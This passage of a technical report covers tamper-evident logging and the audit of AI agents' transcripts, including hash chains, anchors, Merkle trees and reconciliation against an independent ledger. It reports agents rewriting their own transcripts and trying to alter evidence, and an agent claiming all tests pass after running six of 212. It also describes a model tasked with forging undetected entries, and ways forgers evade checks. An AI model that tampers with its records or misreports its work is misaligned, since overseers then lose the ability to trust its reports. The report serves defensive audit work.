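| The record passes the validity rules for its own format | 8 of 64 | 0 |

The first check was wrong in 75% of cases, not far below the 87.5% error rate from accepting everything. This shows why an auditor shouldn't accept a record merely because it exists or carries a hash. Solozobov chose the mixture of cases, so the percentages don't measure how often real records are insufficient.

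Solozobov also tested a scorer that judged eight properties of each decision separately. It accepted the eight complete cases and rejected every deficient one, but only 56% of its individual judgments were correct. An auditor who used it would often not have learned exactly what a rejected record was missing.

An auditor can turn known defects in agent transcripts into similar rules. A program could flag every tool call without a result, every test verdict that conflicts with its exit code, and every claimed test run without a matching command. It would catch some of the rewrites that the volunteers missed, but not an omission that removed both a call and its result and left no other trace.

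### Voters and altered ballots

Elections offer a comparable test, outside AI, of whether people notice an altered record. A ballot marking device prints a voter's choices on paper, and the voter can check the paper before a scanner counts it. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* that if malicious software prints the wrong name, a later audit of the paper can't reveal the change. They tested 241 participants in a realistic polling place, according to the abstract reprinted by Election Law Blog. The participants missed over 93% of the errors on their printed ballots, according to the University of Michigan's *Not enough voters detecting ballot errors and potential hacks, study finds* (2020).

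Voters seem to miss altered ballots largely because they don't look. *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand* (Appel) describes a study at a real polling place in which half the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots. The rest looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) likewise concluded that most voters can verify a ballot but most don't. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, 2022), participants were required to compare the printed ballot with the list of choices they had voted from, and they made only 4 errors in 1,440 contests.

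Those participants could compare each line of the ballot with a list of the correct choices. The volunteers who read the coding records were also looking for alterations, but they had no second account of the steps in between. Dai and colleagues did keep a separate log outside the harness. Giving the models this log as well changed how often they named the fault by no more than two points in the main runs, and the researchers had a program search the two accounts for alterations.

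## How hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees expose changes

A careful reader can miss a skillful alteration, but a program can detect a changed entry without understanding it. This works if the harness stores a fingerprint of each entry when writing the entry, and if a forger who alters the entry cannot also replace the fingerprint. Storing fingerprints is easy, and most of the effort in designing a tamper-evident log goes into preventing forgers from replacing them.

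### Fingerprints and fixed formats

A *cryptographic hash function* turns any text or file into a fixed-length value called a hash. Most designs for agent logs use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Even a small change to the input gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of "test" begins 9f86d081, and the hash of "Test" begins 532eaabd. Anyone can compute a hash, because the function involves no secret. But nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash, so a forger can't alter a log entry without changing its hash.

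A hash depends on the exact characters, not on their meaning. These two lines hold the same data but have different hashes:

```
{"seq":4,"exit_code":0}
{"exit_code": 0, "seq": 4}
```

A program that rearranged the fields while exporting a log would therefore cause a false alarm. To prevent this, the harness puts every entry into a *canonical format*, one fixed way of writing the same data, before it computes the hash. RFC 8785, a published specification, defines one for JSON, the format of the two lines above. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format instead, on the grounds that JSON's numbers and accented characters are too likely to vary between programs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that screenshots, attachments and redacted passages need fixed rules as well.

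### A chain of four entries

The agent in the billing example made four tool calls, and the harness logged each one. In a hash chain, the harness computes each fingerprint from the previous fingerprint and the new entry:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)
```

H is the hash function, e_i is entry number i, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0, such as a row of zeros. With invented, shortened fingerprints, the billing log looks like this:

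```
e_1  run pytest, exit code 1     h_1 = H(h_0 || e_1) = 41c7...9e
e_2  edit billing/dates.py       h_2 = H(h_1 || e_2) = d25b...03
e_3  edit billing/invoice.py     h_3 = H(h_2 || e_3) = a90f...12
e_4  run pytest, exit code 0     h_4 = H(h_3 || e_4) = 6e38...b7
```

Each entry also stores the fingerprint before it in its `prev` field, so entry 3 contains h_2.

Two months later the billing program crashes on a December invoice. Someone who wants to hide the faulty edit changes the file name in entry 2 to `billing/rates.py`. A checking program recomputes each fingerprint from the entry and its `prev` field, and compares the result with the next entry:

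| Entry | Recomputed fingerprint | Compared with | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41c7...9e | `prev` in entry 2 | yes |
| 2 (altered) | 88f0...5c | `prev` in entry 3, which is d25b...03 | no |
| 3 | a90f...12 | `prev` in entry 4 | yes |
| 4 | 6e38...b7 | the latest fingerprint, if someone kept it | yes |

Only one check fails, but it shows where the change is. If the forger corrects the `prev` field in entry 3, that entry gets a new fingerprint, which doesn't match the `prev` field in entry 4.

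A checking program can also report what kind of mismatch it found. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' tool calls from a separate machine, distinguishes a gap in the sequence numbers, a link to the wrong predecessor, and an entry that doesn't match its own hash.

### What a chain alone misses

Anyone can compute the hash function, so the forger can recompute every fingerprint from entry 2 onward, and all the links will match again. The new h_2, h_3 and h_4 will differ from the original values, but an auditor who never saw the originals can't tell.

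Deleting entries from the end of the log is easier still. Suppose a fifth entry recorded an upload of customer invoices. If the forger deletes it, the first four entries still form a valid chain, and nothing in them indicates that a fifth existed.

An *anchor* solves both problems. It is a copy of the log's latest fingerprint, held by a party who can't rewrite the log. For example, the developer could email h_4 to an outside auditor at the end of the run. A recomputed chain would end in a different value, and a shortened one would stop before h_4. An anchor protects only the entries that existed when its holder received it, so a forger can still rewrite later ones.

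Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain without an anchor by editing, deleting and swapping events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain exposed all the swaps, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because there was no later event to check it against. That 90% detection rate doesn't apply generally, because the researchers deliberately included the last two positions. Their simulated forger evidently didn't recompute the rest of the chain, since doing so would have hidden every change.

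### Signatures and control of the key

A *digital signature* lets an auditor check who approved a fingerprint. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the harness signs every entry, a forger without the private key can recompute the chain but can't sign the new entries. Signatures also expose changes to the last entry. They don't expose truncation, because the remaining entries still have valid signatures.

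The protection a signature gives depends on who controls the signing key. If the key is on the machine that runs the agent, the machine's owner or anyone who takes it over can sign a replacement log. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), a proposed log format, has the platform that operates the log sign each statement, so an agent can't forge its own record. *aiAuthZ* keeps all keys off the machine that runs the agent. These arrangements offer less protection if the company under audit also operates the signing machine.

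Brömme suggests storing keys in special hardware, or using *threshold signatures*, which several parties have to produce together. Both make a key harder to steal, but an attacker who controls the software that submits entries for signing may not need the key.

### Keys that change after every entry

In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to protect old log entries even if an attacker takes over the logging machine and finds its key, a property called *forward integrity*. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a similar system that also prevents the attacker from reading the old entries.

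Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, describe how the Schneier–Kelsey system works. Applied to the billing log, it has these steps:

1. The logging machine and a trusted server share a secret key, A_1.
2. The machine writes entry 1 and uses A_1 to compute a *seal* on h_1. The seal is a message authentication code, a kind of hash that requires a secret key.
3. The machine puts A_1 through a one-way function to produce A_2, then erases A_1.
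4. It seals entry 2 with A_2, and continues in the same way.

An attacker who breaks in just before entry 4 finds A_4. The attacker can't reverse the one-way function to recover the earlier keys, and so can't make new seals for entries 1 to 3. The server still has A_1 and can compute every later key from it, so it can check every seal.

The server must check every seal. The attacker could change entry 2, recompute the chain, leave the old seals in place and write entry 4 with a valid seal. If an auditor asked the server to confirm only the last seal, the altered log would pass. Ma and Tsudik call this *delayed detection*, because the server can detect the change only after it receives the whole log and checks each seal.

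They also found that neither system exposes truncation, because events happen at irregular times and the server doesn't know how many entries to expect. Their solution combines all the seals into one that an attacker can't take apart, so a log with missing entries no longer matches it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) made another improvement by using public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it.

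Forward integrity doesn't protect entries written after the break-in. It also requires that the logging machine followed the protocol until then. A company could keep a copy of the key A_1 and use it to rewrite its agent's log later, and an auditor can't confirm that the company erased the key.

### Trusted timestamps

A signature alone doesn't show when someone made it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces hash chains back to a method that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published in 1991 to make it hard to give a digital document a false date.

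A common method today follows the internet standard RFC 3161. The harness sends a fingerprint to a *timestamp authority*, which adds the time, signs both, and returns the result as a token. The authority doesn't receive the log itself.

A token shows that the fingerprint existed by the time stamped on it. If the authority stamped h_4 at 14:05 on 5 October, someone who alters the log in December can get a new token, but it will have a December date. The token doesn't show when the agent acted, since a harness could write an entry hours late and then have it stamped.

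Timestamps don't reliably expose truncation. If the harness obtained a timestamp token for every entry, the token for h_3 would still match a log cut after entry 3. To detect the cut, the auditor would need to know that a later token existed.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against an anchor, an auditor with a hash chain needs every fingerprint or entry after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, made such checks much cheaper with a *Merkle tree*, which combines hashes in pairs. The tree for the billing log has three levels:

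```
root = H(P || Q)
P = H(L_1 || L_2)            Q = H(L_3 || L_4)
L_1 = H(e_1)  L_2 = H(e_2)   L_3 = H(e_3)  L_4 = H(e_4)
```

Suppose an auditor has entry 2 and a trusted copy of the root. The logger supplies L_1 and Q, which form an *inclusion proof*. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get L_2, combines it with L_1 to get P, and combines P with Q. If the result equals the root, entry 2 is in the log and unchanged.

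Each time the log doubles in size, an inclusion proof grows by only one hash. A million is slightly less than 2 to the power of 20, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's proof took 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes.

A *consistency proof* shows that entries have only been added to the end of a log. Suppose the auditor saved the root, P, when the log had two entries. When the log has four, the logger presents the new root and Q, the hash covering the third and fourth entries. If P and Q combine to give the new root, the first two entries are unchanged and in the same order.

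The logger could still keep two versions of the log and show each to a different auditor. Each version would pass every check, so auditors have to compare the roots they received or get them from a public source. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this *fork* at ten positions. The chain and the tree alone exposed none of the forks, but comparing roots with anchored ones exposed all ten.

Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates specified in RFC 9162, uses inclusion and consistency proofs at very large scale. *Right to History* (2026) proposes the same technique for logging what agents do on a computer.

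Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger may be dishonest from the start, an assumption that fits cases where a company keeps its own agent's log. They also require frequent audits, because a logger that knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries beneath it without being caught.

### Which changes each protection exposes

The table assumes that the forger can rewrite the stored log. "Yes" means that a check exposes the change. With changing keys, "Yes" applies only to entries written before the break-in, and with anchors, only to entries the anchor covers.

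| Protection | Edit | Deletion from the middle | Insertion | Reordering | Truncation | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, not recomputed by the forger | yes, except in the last entry | yes | yes, except at the end | yes | no | no |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, recomputed by the forger | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Chain with signatures, key out of the forger's reach | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
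| Chain with signatures, key in the forger's hands | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Chain with changing keys, every seal checked | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Chain with timestamps stored beside it | only by a late date | only by a late date | only by a late date | only by a late date | no | only by a late date |
| Chain or Merkle tree with an outside anchor | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

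Only the anchor exposes all six changes. Signatures are still useful alongside it because an anchored fingerprint doesn't identify who wrote the entries. A Merkle tree is as easy to recompute as a chain, so its advantage is shorter proofs.

Even an anchored log can contain entries that were false when the harness sealed them. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 such omissions and fabrications.

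### A draft format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif submitted it as an individual, so it has no official standing. Competing proposals include Hood's draft and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026).

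The August 2026 version requires 12 fields in every entry:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the entry, the session and the agent | `record_id`, `session_id`, `agent_id`, `agent_version` |
| Describe the action | `action_type`, `action_detail`, `outcome` |
| Put the entries in order and link them | `timestamp`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` |
| Give the level of identity checking and the moment of writing | `trust_level`, `record_phase` |

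Signatures and RFC 3161 timestamps are optional. To protect privacy, the format prohibits raw inputs and outputs and stores their hashes instead. A log of the billing run would contain the hash of the command `pytest tests/test_dates.py`, but not the command itself. An auditor would need a transcript or another store that contains the command to see that the agent had tested only one file.

The `record_phase` field, new in this version, shows whether the harness wrote an entry before, during or after the action. Sharif added it because a log written afterward can't prove that a policy check came first. If a payment agent asks permission to send £500, an entry written before the transfer is evidence that someone or something made a decision in time. But the harness fills in this field itself, so a dishonest one could write the entry afterward and mark it "pre_execution". An RFC 3161 timestamp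 token dated before the bank's record of the transfer would be much better evidence.

The format also partly addresses truncation. A session should end with a closing entry that contains the number of entries and a hash of the whole sequence. If someone cuts off the end of the log, the closing entry disappears. It is also missing when an agent crashes, and under the draft, monitoring software should then add an artificial closing entry. An auditor needs outside evidence to tell truncation from a crash, so Sharif recommends storing the session hash in a separate system.

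He also suggests keeping two copies of the log. The agent's operator would control a searchable copy, and a compliance team or outside auditor would control one that nobody can edit. Software would compare them every hour or day.

### The measured cost of Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a working system and measured its cost. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

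- the action that the model proposed
- any policy checks
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources that the agent had read
- the versions of the software
- any other agent that had delegated the task

It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit logging it.

The recorder links the events in a hash chain and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree. It then chains the trees together:

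```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

M_t is the root of the tree for batch t, and the system anchors R_t on a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many computers. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch no longer links to the one before it. The blockchain receives only hashes, not the events.

The researchers added one layer of protection at a time and recorded 10,000 artificial events in each of 30 runs:

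| Configuration | Median time per event | Slowest 1% of events, at least | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 20.3 microseconds | 0.03 milliseconds | 272 bytes |
| Structured fields | 6.0 microseconds | 0.01 milliseconds | 476 bytes |
| With hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 0.08 milliseconds | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
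| With signed anchors | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds per event, compared with about 20 for an ordinary log, so the protection adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The researchers describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but it is the total. The slowest events, which take about 30 milliseconds or more, are those where the recorder closes a batch and signs it. These delays would not be noticeable in a run where each tool call takes a second. On 38 events from five real SWE-agent runs, the full system took about 14 microseconds longer per event than an ordinary log.

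Anchoring costs money as well as time. The researchers measured the computing work on a test blockchain and estimated prices from it. The table gives the cost of 100,000 events and the time between anchors at one event per second:

| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum's main chain | Cost on a cheaper secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
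| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

More frequent anchors leave a forger less time to change recent events. The dollar figures depend on assumed prices, but the secondary network would remain inexpensive even if those prices rose tenfold. An event count isn't always a good trigger for closing a batch. The five real runs contained only 38 events in total, too few to fill one batch of 100. An operator could instead close a batch at the end of each run.

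The structured fields also made events easier to find. In one artificial incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the right field returned only that match. The researchers wrote both searches, so a skilled investigator might have written a better text search.

Anchors other than a blockchain are possible, but the researchers didn't test them. They think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamp authority or shared log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already trust it. A public blockchain is mainly useful when two organizations are in a dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. Even then, the auditor has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, and someone has to have kept the events. If the events are lost, the anchor proves only that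 a log existed.

### Choosing what to anchor

Brömme proposed a blockchain-anchored design in response to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had tried to alter evidence in their own transcripts. His system captures an event, converts it to a canonical format, hashes it and anchors the hash on a blockchain. It then issues a certificate with the event's type, time and verification method, which an auditor can use later to check the stored event. The proposal includes no measurements, so the system's overhead is unknown.

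Unlike Agent Flight Recorder, this design treats events differently according to risk. It groups routine messages into periodic batches, but may anchor each human approval, data transfer or permission change separately and immediately.

Anchoring events to a blockchain separately can make their order misleading. Suppose a security analyst approves a change to a cloud system and an agent then carries it out. Fees and network delays could cause the blockchain to record the action before the approval, as if the agent had acted without permission. Brömme therefore recommends that a gateway number the events and link them by hash before anchoring them. The numbers show the order in which the gateway received the events, but not whether one caused another.

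### Deleting personal data

A customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. The simplest solution is to keep the data out of the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the entry contains a hash of the data, and the encrypted data is stored beside it. The system can delete the encrypted data without changing the entry, and it records the deletion in a new entry.

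Sharif replaces the whole entry with a *tombstone*, which keeps the entry's identifier, time and links but not its content. The tombstone has a different hash from the original entry, so it also stores the original hash, which the checking program accepts instead. If someone replaced entry 2 of the billing log this way, the tombstone would contain d25b...03, which still matches entry 3.

The program can't recompute the deleted entry's original hash, so it can't confirm anything else in the tombstone, including the type of action the entry described. An operator could misuse tombstones by erasing an embarrassing entry and citing a privacy request. An auditor should ask for evidence of the request and for a separate entry showing who carried out the deletion.

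Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor can receive the keys for some events without being able to read the rest. The operator can also erase an event by destroying keys, but deleting the event's key isn't enough, because the system derives it from a batch key. The system derives the batch key from a master secret, so anyone who still has that secret could recreate both keys.

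A hash can also reveal personal data that someone can guess. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all in under a minute. In Sharif's example log, the `input_hash` beginning 9f86d081 is the hash of the word "test". Adding a long random value to the data before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the data, prevents such guesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that erasing keys may not satisfy European privacy law, depending on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining data reveals.

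### Presenting the result to a person

Software has to do the verification, because people can't compute SHA-256 by eye, and comparing 64-character strings is tedious and easy to get wrong. The auditor should run the software on a separate machine and get the anchor directly from its holder, because a forger who controls the operator's website could make it falsely show that the log is unchanged.

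The software then has to present the result clearly to someone who may know nothing about hashes. Agent Flight Recorder gives one of three verdicts: "verified", "tampered" or "incomplete". Sharif wants a pass or fail for each check, with the identifier of any entry that failed. Sharif's approach is more useful for an investigation because it shows the auditor where to look.

Sharif's draft requires the word "tampered" for any broken chain, but also acknowledges that a crash or damaged storage can break one. The word can therefore wrongly imply that someone altered the log. "Entry 2 doesn't match the fingerprint in entry 3" is accurate whatever the cause.

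"Verified" can mislead too. The green check marks in the Magentic-UI study may have made people more confident in wrong answers, and a reader could easily take a check mark beside a log to mean that the agent behaved well. Neither Bindschaedler and colleagues nor Sharif report testing their results on people. A safer display would state what the software checked and what it couldn't check:

```
Run r-118: 4 entries, all unchanged since 5 October 2026, 14:05 UTC
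Compared with: fingerprint held by the outside auditor
Signatures: 4 of 4 valid
Not checked: whether the entries were true when written
Not checked: whether the harness logged every action
```

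## Checking the agent's log against an independent record

An auditor can't tell from a hash chain, even one with an outside anchor, whether the entries were true when the harness wrote them or whether the harness wrote an entry for every action. The hash chain that the harness kept over its own record verified in all 28 aider runs where Dai and colleagues made the harness leave out a reply or invent a paragraph.

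The chain worked as designed. The harness computed each fingerprint from whatever it wrote, so a false paragraph received a valid fingerprint and an omitted reply received none. An auditor needs evidence that the log is complete as well as unaltered, and a better chain can't provide evidence that it is complete.

### Why a company's own log can't prove compliance

Zhao and colleagues give a short proof of this limit, with these assumptions and definitions:

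- The *audited party* is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave out an action, but it never logs one that didn't happen.
- *Independent writers*, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions.
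- A *rule* reads the records and returns a verdict on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A *sound* rule never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Suppose a company claims that its agent sent no customer data outside the company during the billing run. The agent may have made only the four tool calls in the log, or it may also have uploaded the invoices without the harness logging it. The log, its fingerprints and the anchored value h_4 would be the same in both cases.

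If R(w) stands for the records that the rule reads in world w, then:

```
R(world 1) = R(world 2)
so  verdict(R(world 1)) = verdict(R(world 2))
```

The claim is true in world 1 and false in world 2, so "contradicted" would be wrong in the first and "supported" in the second. A sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable". This is Zhao and colleagues' Lemma 1.

Corollary 1 applies the lemma to any claim that every action complied with a policy. A sound rule can never return "supported" for such a claim if, whatever happened, one more forbidden action could have taken place without changing the independent records that the rule reads. If the claim is already false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, it would be false in a world with one added forbidden action that the audited party leaves out of its log. The records would be the same in that world, so the lemma applies.

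Corollary 3 covers signatures, hash chains and anchors. If the audited party never submits an entry for the forbidden action, its signed entries and their anchor are identical whether or not the action happened, and everything verifies in both cases.

The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is generous, and it did not hold in the aider test. Dropping it makes the log no more conclusive, because even more possible histories then fit the same records.

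The proof sets a demanding standard because a sound rule must never be wrong. An auditor who accepts some risk of error could still give weight to a log from a harness with a good history. A company's own log can also be evidence against it, for example if the log records the upload. Zhao and colleagues require evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, which doesn't always have to be a second log of every action. For the invoices, independent proof that the agent had no network access might be enough.

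### What current frameworks keep

None of the 16 agent frameworks in Dai and colleagues' survey keeps an independent record. The researchers also had a language model place each framework on a five-level scale:

| Level | What the framework keeps | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No lasting session record, or one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal use | 14 |
| 1 | An append-only session record by the harness, with or without its own checksum | 2 |
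| 2 | A second record from outside the harness, compared with the first | 0 |
| 3 | Level 2 with an outside anchor | 0 |
| 4 | A log kept by several parties | 0 |

The frameworks at level 0 include OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Cline and moatless-tools are also at level 0; they keep an append-only log of some events but rewrite or delete their session records. At level 1, deepseek-harness computes a checksum over its own record, and aider keeps its chat history in an ordinary file that it only adds to.

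The survey required public source code, so it leaves out Claude Code. It also can't show whether a company runs a separate monitor beside its agent, only that the framework doesn't provide one.

An agent can sometimes change its own transcript. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the kernel writes an operating system's audit trail, whereas an agent's transcript sits in files that the agent's tools can modify. Two of three command-line agents rewrote their transcripts in bypass mode, and all three accepted a forged entry as a user message when they resumed a session.

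Records can also lose entries without tampering. Dropped replies in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5 left 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent (9%) out of the record. Of these, 21 were in replies with several calls, and 14 included a time limit, an argument that GPT-5.5 tended to add but SWE-agent doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

### How to make and compare a second record

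A harness has to call the model, and it has to act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues record both from outside the harness, in a log they call the *ledger*. Their method has six steps:

1. Put a logging proxy between the harness and the model. Every request and reply passes through the proxy, which stores the text.
2. Use the operating system to log every program that starts and every file that changes. A later version also logs each program's exit code.
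3. Keep the harness away from the ledger. In the strictest tests, the harness had no access to the part that records model traffic and programs, and its only route to the network was the proxy. The database accepts new rows but refuses changes and deletions, and a hash chain with outside timestamps protects the rows.
4. Copy the harness's own record while the harness is writing it, so that any later edit is visible.
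5. Split both accounts into *units*. A unit is one piece of the agent's text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool.
6. Search in both directions. A ledger unit that the harness's record lacks is an omission. A unit in the harness's record that the ledger lacks is a fabrication or a rewrite.

Searching in both directions is called *reconciliation*. Financial auditors use the same idea when they trace a bank's confirmation into a company's books. Here a program does the search, so the check doesn't depend on a person noticing something suspicious. The program looks for each unit of the harness's record within a single ledger row, so a forger can't assemble a false sentence from pieces of several genuine ones.

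Some text legitimately appears in only one of the two records. For example, when a run reaches its time limit, the harness may have recorded the last tool output but never sent it to the model. The program needs an exemption for each such case. Dai and colleagues define exemptions by an entry's position and type rather than its wording. They replaced a draft exemption that recognized the phrases in aider's error messages, because a forger could quote those phrases in a false entry to get it exempted.

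The ledger also has to contain enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct what the agent did. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example of an inadequate log, which records a database call but not the query or the data it returned.

### The billing run with two false entries

Suppose the harness falsifies the log of the billing run in two places. It leaves out the model's reply after the second edit, which was "Invoices issued in December will still fail." It then inserts the result "212 passed in 9.41 seconds" for a full test run that never took place.

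The comparison gives these findings, with the units shortened:

| Unit | In the ledger | In the harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 3: edit `billing/invoice.py` | yes | yes | match |
| Reply: "Invoices issued in December will still fail." | yes | no | omission |
| Call 4: run `pytest tests/test_dates.py` | yes | yes | match |
| Result 4: 6 passed | yes | yes | match |
| Result: 212 passed in 9.41 seconds | no | yes | fabrication |
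| Agent's report: "All tests pass." | yes | yes | match |

The omission is the more serious finding because the agent had pointed out the fault that later crashed the program. An auditor with only the harness's record would have blamed the agent for missing it.

The log of programs gives separate evidence about the invented result. It shows two test runs, both of the file `tests/test_dates.py`, and no run of the full suite.

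In the last row, the sentence "All tests pass" matches because the agent did write it, even though the agent ran only six of the 212 tests. Reconciliation can confirm that the agent made a statement, but the auditor still has to check whether the statement is true.

### How many alterations the comparison found

The program found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs in the 28 falsified aider runs. It reported nothing on 28 unfalsified aider runs of the same tasks.

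Dai and colleagues then tested the method under conditions closer to an audit. The program received one record at a time with its ledger, but no unaltered copy. The held-out records came from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the researchers used only after writing their rules for splitting records into units. For the next test, with GPT-5.5, they fixed every rule and exemption before the first run.

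| Records | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | All alterations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 (95%) |
| All rules fixed beforehand, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 (97%) |
| Same fixed rules, cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 (93%) |

Human and model readers did far worse on similar alterations, mainly because they had nothing to compare the record with. The figure for cline and opencode counts all 8 of opencode's omissions, but the scoring program that the researchers had committed to found only 3 because it couldn't read opencode's database export properly. The researchers decided to decode the export and count all 8 after they had seen the result.

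The false-alarm rate is harder to determine. In the held-out test, the check for added text flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records (32%) under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms came from a final tool output that the harness never sent back to the model. The researchers had already exempted this case in one format, and they then extended the exemption to two more. With all the exemptions, the check flagged only one unaltered record, but the researchers had written some of the exemptions after reading these records.

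The test with fixed rules avoids that problem. The check for added text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records, and later none of the 56 from cline and opencode. Zero flags in 84 records is still consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of about 4%. If 1 record in 100 contained an alteration, the rate would have to be below about 1% for most flags to be right. However, a flag from this method is much easier to confirm or dismiss than a reader's suspicion, because it identifies the exact unit missing from one of the accounts.

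A check that flags nothing might be too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the program flagged all of them.

The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all from SWE-agent. The flags were correct, since tool calls were missing from those records, but they show that an omission isn't proof of tampering. Under the thresholds the researchers had set beforehand, the check also failed to flag four of the 19 runs with missing calls, so it did less well on these natural omissions than on the artificial ones.

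### Text that a forger can reuse

Dai and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being caught. In 65 attempts it wrote new text, and the program caught all of them. In the other 35 it copied something the agent had said elsewhere in the run, and the program missed all of them.

Copied text can be misleading. If an agent writes "All tests pass" and then edits the code again, a harness could repeat the sentence after the edit, as if the agent had tested the new version. The program would accept the repeated sentence because it appears in the ledger.

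The researchers repaired the rule so that each stored message can account for only one entry in the record. They froze the repaired rule and told the model about it, and the program then caught all 50 attempts in a second round. However, the stricter rule flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline records, while the original flagged none. It still permits repeated tool outputs because some harnesses legitimately store them twice, so a repeated test result might get through, although the log of programs would show only one test run.

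Other gaps come from what the proxy can't record:

- **The last tool output.** If the run ends before the harness returns a result to the model, the proxy never receives that result. The one rewrite missed in the test with fixed rules changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. The program's exit code would reveal this change, but not a change to other details in the text.
- **The user's instructions.** The check for added text doesn't read the prompts that a harness writes. An auditor who wants to know what the developer asked for needs the developer's own copy.
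- **Copies for display.** Opencode keeps a second copy of each file it reads, to show on screen. Both of the opencode rewrites that the program missed were in this copy, which the rules don't cover.

### A harness that also lies to the model

The proxy doesn't help if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in its record, because the two accounts then agree. Dai and colleagues built such a harness from mini-swe-agent. Whenever the task's test failed, the harness changed the output to a pass before sending it to the model or writing it to the record.

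Eleven of the 14 runs had a failing result to change. In all 11, the proxy's log contained the false pass, but the operating system had recorded the test program's real exit code. A program that compared exit codes flagged all 11 runs and none of the 14 honest runs.

One reader, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the repairs less accurately when it had more evidence. The model repaired the code in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the two runs where the fault remained, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly said so when it had only the harness's record, but called both faults fixed when it also had the ledger. The false pass in the ledger is proof only of what the harness told the model. Two runs are too few to generalize from, but they illustrate why an auditor should have a program compare the accounts before anyone reads them.

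### Who controls the ledger

The *operator*, the company that runs the whole system, can alter the ledger even though the harness can't. It owns the database, so it could remove the protections, delete the rows about an upload and build a new chain. If the operator is also the audited party, the ledger isn't independent in Zhao and colleagues' sense. It can still reveal faults in the harness, but it can't settle a dispute between the operator and its customer.

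The model provider may hold copies of the agent's model calls that the operator can't change. In the test with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls within 24 hours of each run. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the checks gave the same findings whether the researchers used the provider's copies or the ledger.

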